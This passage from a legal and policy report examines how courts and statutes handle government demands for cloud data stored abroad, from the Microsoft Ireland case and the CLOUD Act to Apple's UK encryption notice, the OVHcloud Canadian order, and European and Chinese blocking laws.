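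Lynch thought the customer's nationality should matter, though the record did not show what it was. If the customer was Irish, Ireland would have a considerable grievance. The case would look different if the customer was an American living in the United States who had lied about his address to hide a crime. Lynch still sided with Microsoft, because he saw no sign that Congress had considered such situations when it passed the law in 1986. He urged Congress to rewrite it and said he had no illusion that the court's ruling was "a rational policy outcome".

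### A tied vote and four dissents

The government asked the full court to rehear the case. On 24 January 2017 the judges split four to four, short of the majority needed for a rehearing, so the ruling stood. Three other judges had recused themselves. Lynch could not vote because he had taken senior status, a form of semi-retirement, and the third panel member could not because he was a visiting trial judge.

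*Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) contains a dissent from each of the four Second Circuit judges who wanted a rehearing. Dennis Jacobs argued that privacy has no location, so it cannot determine where a warrant takes effect. He thought it was enough that Microsoft "need only touch some keys in Redmond, Washington" to get the emails. José Cabranes and Reena Raggi examined the statute more closely, pointing out that Microsoft needed neither a warrant nor its customer's permission to move the emails to the United States. They reasoned that the act restricted only Microsoft's disclosure of the emails to someone else, which would happen in the United States.

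Cabranes also described how providers had reacted. Google spread individual accounts over several countries and had begun handing over only the parts that were in the United States when a warrant arrived. Only Google's American employees could see a whole account, so Cabranes feared that a foreign government might be unable to get the rest either. Yahoo told investigators that it would not even preserve data held abroad. *Divided 4-4 Second Circuit Denies Rehearing In Microsoft Ireland Case*, a post on the legal blog Just Security, noted that the ruling blocked warrants for data stored abroad even when the suspect was American and the crime was local.

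Carney replied that providers always disclose data to the US government in the United States, so on the dissenters' reasoning no such warrant would ever count as foreign. She imagined an Irish provider with an American branch and an Irish customer whose emails were stored in Ireland. On that reasoning, American prosecutors could get the emails through the branch even if Irish law forbade the disclosure. She and Jacobs both worried that other governments might claim the same power over Americans' data.

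Christopher Droney, the fourth dissenter, wanted to distinguish between providers by where they had their headquarters. He wrote that the situation would be "quite different" if customers had knowingly chosen a provider based abroad. But American courts had already made Marc Rich and the Bank of Nova Scotia produce their records, although both companies had their headquarters abroad.

Federal trial judges outside New York, Connecticut and Vermont did not have to follow the Second Circuit, and many declined to, so whether a provider had to hand over emails stored abroad could depend on which court had issued the warrant. On 3 February 2017 Thomas Rueter, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, ordered Google to comply with warrants for emails that it might have stored abroad. He reasoned that moving the data to California would not meaningfully interfere with customers' control of it, and that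 any invasion of privacy would happen in the United States. Judges in Washington, D.C., California and elsewhere ruled against Google later that year.

### Ireland offers another way

Ireland did not intervene in the trial court, and the US government argued that any conflict with Irish law was therefore speculative. In a brief to the appeals court, Ireland (2014) said that foreign courts had to respect its sovereignty over its own territory whether or not it took part in their proceedings.

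Ireland also said that it would consider a request for the emails "as expeditiously as possible" under the mutual legal assistance treaty it had signed with the United States in 2001. Under the treaty, each country helps the other gather evidence for criminal cases. The United States could have sent a request to Dublin, and the Irish authorities could have used Irish law to obtain the emails and pass them on.

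Prosecutors had called the treaty route burdensome, according to Courthouse News, and such treaties do have limits in general. In 2017 the United States had about 56 of them, including one with every EU country, but none with countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan. A treaty is also of little use if investigators cannot tell which country the data is in. Neither problem applied to this account, which Microsoft had located in Ireland, a treaty country that was offering to act quickly. Judging by Ireland's second brief, the United States had still not made a request four years after the warrant.

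Ireland's position was less firm than its language about sovereignty might suggest, since it did not name any Irish law that Microsoft would break by complying. It also volunteered a case that helped the American side. Irish tax authorities had wanted records from an Irish bank's branch on the Isle of Man, and the Irish Supreme Court held that Irish courts could order a company to produce records from abroad if there was no other way to get them. A court would first have to determine whether the order would violate the other country's law. The judges stressed that the branch was not a separate company, whereas Microsoft's Dublin subsidiary was, so the comparison is not exact.

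In its brief to the US Supreme Court, Ireland (2017) called the treaty the appropriate way to handle such requests. It formally supported neither side but proposed that the court uphold the ruling for Microsoft unless it found an obvious error.

### The Supreme Court drops the case

The Supreme Court agreed in October 2017 to take the government's appeal and heard arguments on 27 February 2018. On 23 March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data in their possession, custody or control even if they keep it abroad. Microsoft would not accept that the new law applied to the old warrant, so the government obtained a new one on 30 March.

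The Department of Justice then told the Supreme Court that nothing was left to decide and asked it to vacate the Second Circuit's ruling, so that nobody could rely on it in later cases about privacy or the foreign reach of American law. On 17 April the justices vacated the ruling and declared the case moot, according to the summary of the Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

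Microsoft's victory in the appeals court therefore left no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court never ruled on what the 1986 act meant. The appeals court had sided with Microsoft because it read the act as not covering data stored abroad. Carney accepted that Congress could extend these warrants to such data, and Lynch wrote that the Constitution did not stop Congress from applying its laws abroad. Congress extended the warrants within two years of the ruling.

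The courts also never had to decide what should happen when a warrant forces a provider to break the law of the country where the data is stored. Microsoft did not ask them to weigh Ireland's interests under comity. It also did not claim that the Dublin subsidiary's separate legal status put the emails beyond the parent company's control, which would have been hard to argue because Microsoft's American staff could retrieve them.

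The dissenters treated the warrant as domestic because Microsoft would hand over the emails in the United States. That reasoning would be harder to apply to an order to shut down the Dublin servers. The government would need either a statute that clearly applied abroad or a court willing to treat the instruction from headquarters as the relevant conduct.

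## The CLOUD Act and what it does and does not allow

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) has two main parts. The first, which Congress wrote in response to the Microsoft Ireland case, applies American disclosure orders to data that a provider keeps abroad. The second lets the US government sign agreements that allow foreign investigators to send their own orders directly to American providers. The act does not give the US government the power to shut down a cloud service, though people often think it does.

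### Preserve, back up or disclose

The CLOUD Act's main rule, section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States (FindLaw, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). It applies to email and messaging services and to companies that rent storage or computing power to the public, including the hyperscalers.

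The CLOUD Act extends the existing duties in the Stored Communications Act to data abroad, so investigators need the same subpoena, court order or warrant as they would for a server in Virginia. Preservation is the easiest to get, because section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, lets an agency request it without going to a judge. The provider must then keep the evidence for 90 days, or 180 if the agency renews the request. Investigators who use a subpoena or court order can also demand a backup copy, which the provider must make within two business days.

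The CLOUD Act does not let a judge order a provider to halt a server, close an account or cut off a customer. A US stop order would have to rest on another law. If that law were vaguely worded, a provider fighting the order could cite the CLOUD Act in its defense, arguing that Congress showed in 2018 that it knew how to write a law covering American companies' servers abroad, and that it covered only preservation and disclosure.

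Congress also did not define control, so the act does not settle when an American parent controls its German subsidiary's data.

### The provider's motion to quash

Under section 2703(h), a provider can ask the court to modify or quash an order for the contents of a customer's communications if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider must file within 14 days of receiving the order, unless the US government or the court allows longer.

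Filing the motion is easier than winning it. The court can grant it only if it finds that disclosure would actually cause a violation, that the customer is indeed foreign, and that the interests of justice favor the provider. On the last point the court considers, as appropriate:

- the interests of the United States, including those of the investigators
- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure
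- the penalties that the provider or its employees would be likely to face
- the customer's location, nationality and connection to the United States
- the provider's own ties to the United States
- how important the information is to the investigation
- whether investigators could get it in time by a less harmful route

The fifth factor in the CLOUD Act's comity test is the provider's ties to the United States, which will probably count against a large cloud provider headquartered in Seattle. The eighth, the foreign authority's interest in the investigation, applies only when American authorities are collecting evidence for another country.

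While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but need not hand it over, unless the court finds that waiting would cause serious harm, such as danger to someone's life or the destruction of evidence. The provider may also tell the foreign government about the order if the customer is a national or resident of that country, even if the court has ordered secrecy.

These protections apply only when the foreign government is "qualifying", meaning it has an executive agreement with the United States in force under the act and its own laws give providers similar chances to object. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. A provider therefore cannot use the motion to raise a conflict with German, French or Irish law, even though a dispute over data on a server in Dublin prompted the act.

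The motion is also least likely to be needed in the countries where it is available. To get an agreement, a foreign government must remove legal restrictions that would prevent providers from answering valid American orders, so often no conflict will remain. A conflict could still arise if a warrant fell outside the agreement. For example, the UK agreement does not let the United States request data about UK persons, according to Richard Salgado, who previously ran Google's work on law enforcement requests, in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (2025).

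### Comity for everyone else

Where the statutory motion does not apply, as with all other countries, the act leaves the common-law standards for comity unchanged. A provider can still ask a judge to weigh German law against American interests, as First National City Bank did in 1968, and the judge will consider much the same factors as under the statute.

But the provider has fewer protections. It has no automatic right to withhold the data while the judge decides, so it must ask for a pause or risk contempt. The act does not give it permission to tell the German government about a secret order. The judge has no statutory list of factors to consider.

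It is also unclear how far comity can limit a warrant. Most of the older cases concerned subpoenas, and Congress expressly left both the "availability" and the application of comity to the common law. A prosecutor could argue that a court has little left to weigh once a judge has found probable cause and Congress has said that it doesn't matter where the data is stored. The provider could answer that Congress would hardly have preserved comity for these orders if it had wanted judges to ignore it.

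### A warrant for files in Frankfurt

Suppose the FBI suspects that a machine maker in Stuttgart paid bribes to win contracts in the United States. The company keeps its internal files with an American cloud provider, on servers in Frankfurt. The FBI first sends the provider a preservation request, and the provider keeps a copy of the files without the company noticing.

Prosecutors then persuade a federal judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant. With a warrant, they do not have to notify the company, and they can ask the judge to bar the provider from telling the company. They serve the warrant at the provider's American headquarters.

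The provider's lawyers might first suggest that prosecutors get the files from the machine maker instead. Justice Department guidance from 2017 recommends this for business customers unless it would compromise the investigation. Here the prosecutors refuse because they think the machine maker's managers would delete evidence.

Next the lawyers check whether the provider controls the files. It almost certainly does if its American engineers can retrieve them. If the machine maker alone holds the encryption key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data, and section 2713 does not require it to be able to decrypt that data.

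The lawyers then find that the statutory motion is unavailable because Germany has no executive agreement with the United States. The machine maker is not a US person, because it is incorporated in Germany, and disclosure might violate EU law, since Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data ordered by foreign courts. If the account belonged to a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, the customer would be a US person and the motion would fail for that reason alone.

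The provider therefore files a motion based on common-law comity and asks the judge to suspend the warrant until the motion is decided. It submits an opinion from a German lawyer on the penalties it might face. It argues that the customer is German, the files have never left Germany, and prosecutors could use the legal assistance treaty between the two countries. The prosecutors reply that the bribes corrupted American contracts, the provider is American, and a treaty request could take many months.

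Judging by the bank cases, the judge would probably uphold the warrant, perhaps after narrowing it to certain employees and dates. The provider could refuse, be held in contempt and appeal, possibly while fines accumulated daily. More likely, it would copy the files and deliver them. Section 2703(e) would protect it from lawsuits in "any court" for doing so, but a German court would have no duty to respect that protection.

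If the secrecy order lasted, the machine maker might first learn of the warrant when prosecutors charged someone.

### How often this happens

Providers' own figures suggest that they rarely disclose foreign business data in response to American orders. AWS has said that since it began counting in 2020, no request has led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Microsoft's transparency reports show far fewer law enforcement demands for business customers than for consumers. Both companies want to reassure foreign customers, and outsiders cannot easily check their figures.

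Low numbers do not guarantee that a provider will never hand over data. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give the US government French citizens' data, entrusted to it through the public purchasing agency UGAP, without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said that he could not, but that it had never happened.

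Critics of American cloud providers have since quoted his answer widely. He described the law accurately, because no company subject to section 2713 could honestly promise to disobey a valid warrant. But his answer added little evidence of how often the US government seeks such data, and it covered only disclosure, not whether Microsoft might have to cut off a French customer.

### Agreements with foreign governments

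The second part of the CLOUD Act deals with foreign governments' requests to American providers. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids these providers to give foreign governments the contents of messages, so it works as a blocking statute. Violations can be a felony, as Salgado (2025) explains in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*. British police investigating a British suspect in London could therefore need American help, usually through a slow treaty request, to read his Gmail.

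An executive agreement lifts the U.S. ban on providers disclosing the contents of communications to a foreign government, but only for the country that signs it. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2523, the attorney general, with the secretary of state's concurrence, must certify that the country's laws offer robust protection for privacy and civil liberties. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement. The attorney general must review the certification every five years, but courts cannot review it.

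Each order from the foreign government must also concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The foreign government may not intentionally target US persons or anyone in the United States. Any duty to comply must come from the foreign country's own law, not from the agreement, so a provider can refuse an order if it is willing to face the consequences in that country.

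The United States and the United Kingdom signed the first agreement in 2019, and it took effect on 3 October 2022. By October 2024 the UK had sent American providers 20,142 requests, according to a Justice Department report that Salgado summarizes. Only 37 were for stored data, and most of the rest were for wiretaps, which treaty requests could not have provided. The UK credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and the seizure of 94 firearms in the first half of 2024. But the UK kept sending treaty requests at the same rate as before, so the agreement did not bring the reduction in the Justice Department's workload that Congress had hoped for.

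The United States sent British providers 63 requests in the same two years. Some of those providers hesitated to answer because they feared liability under British data protection law. Salgado argues that such light use should ease European fears that these agreements would expand American surveillance. That may be true of the agreements, but the 63 requests don't include the orders that Europeans worry about most. The United States does not need an agreement to serve a warrant on Microsoft for data in London, and Covington (2019), a law firm, notes that the agreement is not the only way to get such data.

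Australia's agreement with the United States, signed in 2021, took effect in January 2024. Information Age reports, after a government correction, that Australian agencies had issued 107 orders under it by 3 September 2025. One order can cover several users. The Australian government says that American providers have returned data in as little as three days, while the older mutual legal assistance process regularly takes more than a year. Agencies still make far more requests by other means. In the year to June 2024, before they began using the agreement, they asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple for data 12,827 times.

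The US government has not published a count of its own requests under the Australian agreement. Providers' reports do not give the number either, because Apple left out the orders and Microsoft wrongly said the law allowed it to disclose only whether it had received between 0 and 499 of them.

### Stalled talks with the EU

An agreement with the EU would matter much more for Frankfurt. If German law also gave providers similar rights to object, the agreement could make Germany's government a qualifying one and so let providers file the statutory motion. The European Commission announced formal negotiations on 26 September 2019, and both sides promised to finish quickly, according to Wahl (2019), in *E-Evidence*. The talks lapsed, but the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and European Commission Announces Resumption of U.S. and EU Negotiations* reports that they resumed, with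 a meeting planned in Stockholm.

The EU-US talks have since stopped again. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) is based partly on a May 2026 workshop with officials, companies and researchers. Participants said the talks were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 and have been frozen since. They said the obstacles were political, including the wider loss of trust after Washington's demands to control Greenland. A meeting of EU and US justice ministers disappeared from the official calendar for June 2026 without explanation.

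The EU has claimed a similar power. Since 18 August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country directly order a provider to produce data, even if the provider is based outside the EU. American law may forbid an American provider to comply with such an order for the contents of a message, and a US warrant for data in Europe may conflict with the GDPR. DFRLab concludes that only a political agreement can resolve these conflicts.

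Canada was also still negotiating in June 2025, when Salgado urged Congress to support both agreements. Lawfare described both sets of talks as lengthy.

### Apple's encrypted backups

A British order to Apple tested how far the UK agreement protects American companies from foreign demands. In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. It covered iCloud, Apple's online storage service, including accounts that use Advanced Data Protection. That feature keeps the keys to most of the stored data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read backups or photos even with a warrant. The notice applied to users worldwide, according to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

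The Washington Post revealed the order in February, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users that month. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that the UK agreement barred demands for US persons' data. In the letter from her office, ODNI, she said that her lawyers were preparing an opinion on what the order meant for the agreement. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that two other members, Alex Padilla and Zoe Lofgren, said the order violated the agreement.

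The CLOUD Act gives critics of Britain's order to Apple only limited support. Section 2523 bars an agreement from requiring providers to be able to decrypt data, but Britain had imposed that requirement through its own Investigatory Powers Act. The ban on targeting US persons applies to individual orders for data, and an order to keep a technical ability does not yet require the provider to hand over anyone's data. Britain could have used its domestic law to make Apple keep the keys, then used the agreement to request particular backups in readable form.

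The Justice Department had already taken a narrow view in its November 2024 report to Congress. Providers had warned it that changes to British surveillance law could impede security features they offered worldwide. The department answered that the changes did not "directly implicate" the act's criteria, and renewed the agreement. Salgado wants Congress to make such capability demands a factor in deciding whether a country qualifies. He also wants foreign governments to let American providers tell the Justice Department about secret demands, which British law can currently forbid.

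The United States still had leverage because Britain had made more than 20,000 requests under the agreement and stood to lose that access. IAPP reported that Representative Andy Biggs proposed using the agreement's 30-day termination clause to force a renegotiation. Under US pressure, the British government reportedly replaced the worldwide notice in 2025 with one limited to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, then dismissed Apple's first case on 6 October because circumstances had changed.

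Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group, disclosed on 4 August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is handling it alongside a challenge by Liberty, Privacy International and two individuals (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security.

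The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. A hearing is due in the first half of 2027, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). Apple argues that the Investigatory Powers Act cannot be used to regulate the security services a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

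New British users still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud. Nothing made public shows that the government ordered Apple to withdraw the feature. An order about access to data can therefore lead a provider to withdraw a service rather than change how it works. Apple withdrew the feature only in the United Kingdom, although the notice reportedly covered users worldwide.

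## Laws that forbid compliance with foreign orders

A blocking statute forbids people or companies to comply with certain foreign orders or laws. Britain used one against the American pipeline embargo in 1982, and France, the EU and China have their own. A company that receives an order from abroad can cite the statute in the foreign court and argue that it should not have to commit an offense at home. Courts often reject this argument, and the company must then decide which country's law to break.

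Most of these laws restrict only the disclosure of information. The EU and China also have laws that can forbid a company from cutting off a customer because of foreign sanctions. These are closer to what a host state would need against a cloud shutdown.

### Canada orders OVHcloud to produce data held abroad

OVHcloud, the largest French cloud provider, has its headquarters in Roubaix and a subsidiary, OVH Canada, in Montreal. On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered both companies to produce customer records for the Canadian federal police. The police wanted subscriber details and metadata for four IP addresses, but not the contents of any messages. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia.

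Canada was neither OVH's home state nor the host state for these servers. It had authority over the Montreal subsidiary and the group's two Canadian data centers, and tried to reach the French parent through them.

OVH Canada and its French parent both objected to the order. According to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*, OVH Canada had no technical access to the parent's data in Europe. The parent argued that it did not operate in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. It had preserved the records and wanted the police to request them under the mutual legal assistance treaty between Canada and France. The French justice ministry promised to speed up any such request.

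Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order on 25 September 2025 and gave the companies until 27 October to comply. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, explains the judge's reasoning and criticizes most of it.

The judge found that OVH Canada had enough control over the records, partly because it had once helped the police with an IP address hosted in Germany. The lawyer replies that the parent had cooperated voluntarily in that case, and that a subsidiary does not control its parent just because it can ask for help. The lawyer seems right, because OVH Canada apparently could not instruct its parent or retrieve the data itself. The ruling also gives subsidiaries a reason to stop helping the police informally.

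Perkins-McVey relied on a Canadian doctrine called "virtual presence" to reach the parent directly. In 2018 British Columbia's appeal court held that judges could issue production orders against foreign companies that were present in Canada only online. The case involved the American classified-ads site Craigslist, which had already said it would comply with an order. In *R v Love*, Alberta's appeal court followed the British Columbia decision, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in 2023, as Mostowfi (2023) notes.

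Judge Perkins-McVey found that OVH had a virtual presence in Canada because it operated data centers there and its website presented the group as one global business. The lawyer objects that marketing copy is not evidence of legal control, and that OVH, unlike Craigslist, had refused to accept the court's jurisdiction. The data centers are better evidence of presence than the website, but they belong to the group's Canadian operation, so the judge still had to disregard the separation between the two companies.

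She also held that the police could choose between the treaty and a production order, and that Canada's national security interest outweighed comity.

### The French law of 1968

France passed its blocking statute in 1968 to protect shipping companies from American investigations, and broadened it in 1980. After the Ontario ruling, Lachaud, a member of the National Assembly, asked in *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud* how the government would protect OVH from such orders. The government's reply of 3 March 2026 describes the statute's two prohibitions. Article 1 forbids anyone to give foreign public authorities information that affects France's security, sovereignty, public order or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis forbids providing evidence for foreign court cases or administrative proceedings except through the applicable treaties. An individual who breaks either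 rule faces six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of €90,000.

SISSE, an office in the French economy ministry, helps companies that receive foreign demands. Since 2022 it has been able to issue formal opinions on whether the law applies, which the company can pass on to the foreign authority. It can also ask a French liaison magistrate to explain the law to that authority. SISSE wrote two letters about OVH, in May 2024 and January 2025, warning that giving the records directly to the Canadian police would be illegal.

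Perkins-McVey accepted that the French law applied but gave it little weight. France had rarely enforced it, she saw no real risk that France would prosecute OVH, and courts elsewhere had treated the law as an "empty vessel". In the best-known conviction, France's highest court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information from a director of a French insurer for use in an American lawsuit.

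The Canadian lawyer answers that a law binds people whether or not prosecutors enforce it, and that Canadians would be outraged if a Chinese court told a Toronto company to break Canadian law. But a judge weighing hardship to the company has good reason to ask how likely punishment is. The stronger objection to the ruling is that the police could have used the treaty to get the same records. They would have lost little by doing so, because France had offered to act quickly and OVH had already saved the data.

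### Why American courts discount blocking statutes

The US Supreme Court considered the same French law in 1987, in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court*. Two companies owned by the French state had made a light aircraft that crashed in Iowa. The people injured in the crash sued and asked the companies for documents. The companies replied that the 1968 law forbade them to comply directly, and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad.

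The court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking statute does not remove an American judge's power to order a company to produce evidence, even if obeying would break foreign law. The judge should consider the statute under comity, but only to the extent that its terms and enforcement show the foreign state's interest in keeping specific kinds of material secret.

That is difficult for France to show with a law this broad. The justices thought it would be extraordinary for a French statute to forbid an American judge from asking a French company even simple questions, and especially odd if France owned the company.

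Enforcement matters under *Aérospatiale* because foreign judges have little reason to believe that a government cares about a law it never enforces. France could improve its law's standing abroad by prosecuting a company that obeyed a foreign court, but it would then be punishing one of the companies the law is supposed to protect. That probably helps explain why France has rarely done so.

### OVH faces criminal charges

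In October 2025, OVH asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the ruling. Its lawyers argued that Canadian courts should avoid ordering citizens of friendly states to commit crimes at home. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the production order and with obstruction of justice. Both intend to contest the charges.

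If OVH had considered only the fines, it would probably have obeyed Canada. Canada can fine a company up to C$250,000 for disobeying a production order without a lawful excuse, and its law sets no maximum fine for obstruction. The French fine is €90,000. But OVH's lawyers and managers in France could also face prison there, and OVH sells its services partly on the promise that data will be governed by the law of the place where it is stored. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence of how an American hyperscaler would behave, because a hyperscaler would lose few customers by obeying an American court.

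Ontario's courts sometimes accommodate European law. In a civil case described in *International Comity Prevails* (2024) by Fasken, which represented BMW, the Divisional Court upheld an order that let BMW redact irrelevant personal data because of the GDPR. The other side lost little because the data was irrelevant, whereas the police wanted the very records that France was withholding.

### GDPR Article 48 and Data Act Article 32

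Article 48 of the GDPR, one of two newer EU restrictions on disclosing data to foreign governments, covers personal data. A foreign judgment or official decision that requires a company to transfer or disclose such data can be recognized or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

Article 48 of the GDPR does not completely forbid compliance, because it leaves open the other grounds for transfer in the same chapter. Article 49, for instance, allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest if EU or national law recognizes the interest. A company that receives an American warrant can't treat the warrant itself as permission, but another provision of the GDPR may permit the transfer.

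An American court can enforce its warrant against a parent company in Seattle without European recognition. The greater risk to the provider is the fine for an unlawful transfer, which can reach €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €300 billion, the maximum would be €12 billion. The risk of a fine that large gives the provider a much stronger argument in an American court than France's €90,000 fine does, although the judge would still ask whether regulators had ever imposed such a large fine for obeying a warrant.

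Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU, such as engineering drawings or readings from factory machines. Providers must take technical, organizational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from getting this data where access would conflict with EU or national law. As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. If there is no agreement and compliance would risk such a conflict, the provider may hand over the data only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

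- It requires the order to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for example by showing a link to particular suspects.
- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court has the power to take account of interests that European law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority whether the order meets these conditions. It must ask if it thinks the order may affect the security or defense of the EU or a member state. If the authority doesn't reply within a month, the provider may refuse the order. If the provider complies, it must hand over as little data as it can, and it must tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

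An American search warrant like the one for the Stuttgart machine maker could well pass this test, because it covers particular files and the provider can raise comity in court. Article 32 seems better suited to blocking bulk demands, or secret orders that no court has properly reviewed.

### Deutsche Telekom cuts off an Iranian bank

The EU adopted its Blocking Regulation in 1996 in response to American sanctions that reached European companies trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Article 5 bars companies incorporated in the EU from complying with the foreign laws listed in the regulation's annex, "whether directly or through a subsidiary or other intermediary person". The ban also covers requests from foreign courts and compliance "by deliberate omission". Because it applies to compliance in general, it can forbid a company from cutting off a customer or handing over documents.

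The facts in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) are unusually close to those of a cloud shutdown. Bank Melli belongs to the Iranian state and has a branch in Germany. Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, provided the phone and internet connections the branch needed to do business, and the bank had always paid on time.

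The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and on 5 November reimposed secondary sanctions, which penalize non-Americans for dealing with a target even outside the United States. Deutsche Telekom made about half its revenue in the United States, so it risked large losses if it was penalized.

On 16 November Telekom terminated all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran. Twelve days later a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the bank connected until the ordinary notice periods ran out, the last of them in January 2021. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason. The bank argued that the only reason was the American sanctions.

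German courts disagreed about whether the regulation applied, because no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. An appeals court in Cologne had ruled in February 2020 that the ban did not apply without such an order. Hamburg's appeals court doubted this and asked the EU's highest court, which answered that the ban applies even without an order, because the threat of punishment in the foreign law is enough to make companies comply (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran*, 2021).

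German law would have required the bank to prove that Telekom ended the contract because of the sanctions, but Telekom held the relevant evidence, and a company does not have to explain why it is ending a contract. The court therefore held that if the circumstances at first sight suggest that a company ended a contract to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason.

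If Telekom could not prove this, its termination of the contracts would be void under German law. But the court also held that a national court may not force a company to keep a customer if the economic loss would be disproportionate, because EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Hamburg court had to weigh the regulation's aims against the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses in the United States. It could also consider whether Telekom had asked the European Commission for an exemption, which it apparently had not.

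This limit weakens the regulation for the companies that most want to disobey it. A business with no American customers can ignore the sanctions fairly safely, but one that depends on the American market has the strongest reason to comply with them and the best argument that a European court should let it.

The Commission can exempt a company if not complying with the foreign law would seriously damage the company or the EU. Among other things, it considers whether the applicant has a parent or subsidiaries in the country that made the law, and whether the applicant would lose essential inputs that it cannot reasonably replace. A German subsidiary of an American hyperscaler could cite both factors.

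The regulation also lets European companies recover damages from whoever caused them loss by applying a listed law. Member states set the penalties for violating it. In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000, less than many companies would lose if the United States punished them.

### China's blocking rules

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, even if the data is harmless. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and lose its business license.

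In January 2021, China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules that cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese people and companies from doing normal business with third countries. A Chinese company affected by such a measure must report it within 30 days, and the ministry can then issue an order prohibiting compliance. A company can apply for an exemption from the order. If it obeys the foreign measure without an exemption, those it harms can sue it in China.

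The EU's ban applies automatically to every law in the annex, but the Chinese rules forbid compliance only after the ministry issues an order. The ministry took more than five years to issue one. Fangda Partners, a Chinese law firm, calls the order of 2 May 2026 the first formal blocking order against American measures. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese companies, including the refiner Hengli Petrochemical, over alleged dealings in Iranian oil. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that the order forbids Chinese citizens and organizations to recognize, enforce or comply with these sanctions.

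By then China had a broader law, Decree 835 on countering improper foreign jurisdiction, which its cabinet, the State Council, had issued in April 2026. The decree covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organizations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). It does not require the measure to affect trade with a third country. Zheng, Ying and colleagues list foreign sanctions, export controls and court orders among the measures that may conflict with it.

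Under the decree, the State Council's legal department first decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign country, how much the measure harms China, and any other factor it thinks relevant. Once the department identifies a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out, and the department can issue a prohibition order to a particular company.

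The penalties could hurt a multinational much more than a fine would. The Chinese government can put foreign companies that promote or help carry out such a measure on a "malicious entity list". It can then freeze their assets in China, ban them from investing or trading there, and forbid others to send them data. It can extend these restrictions to companies that a listed company controls. Chinese victims can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the conduct.

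Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) argues that the decree mostly organizes and expands tools China had developed since 2020. A companion decree on supply chains, issued the same month, adds further countermeasures. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns that the two decrees together could put multinationals in conflict with foreign rules. China's government has more freedom than the European Commission to decide which measures to block and how severely to punish compliance, but its prohibitions are also harder for companies to predict.

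### Would these laws forbid a shutdown?

If the United States ordered an American provider to halt its servers in Frankfurt, the French statute, GDPR Article 48, Data Act Article 32 and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would not forbid the provider from complying, even if all four applied there. They restrict only the disclosure or transfer of information, and switching off a server involves neither.

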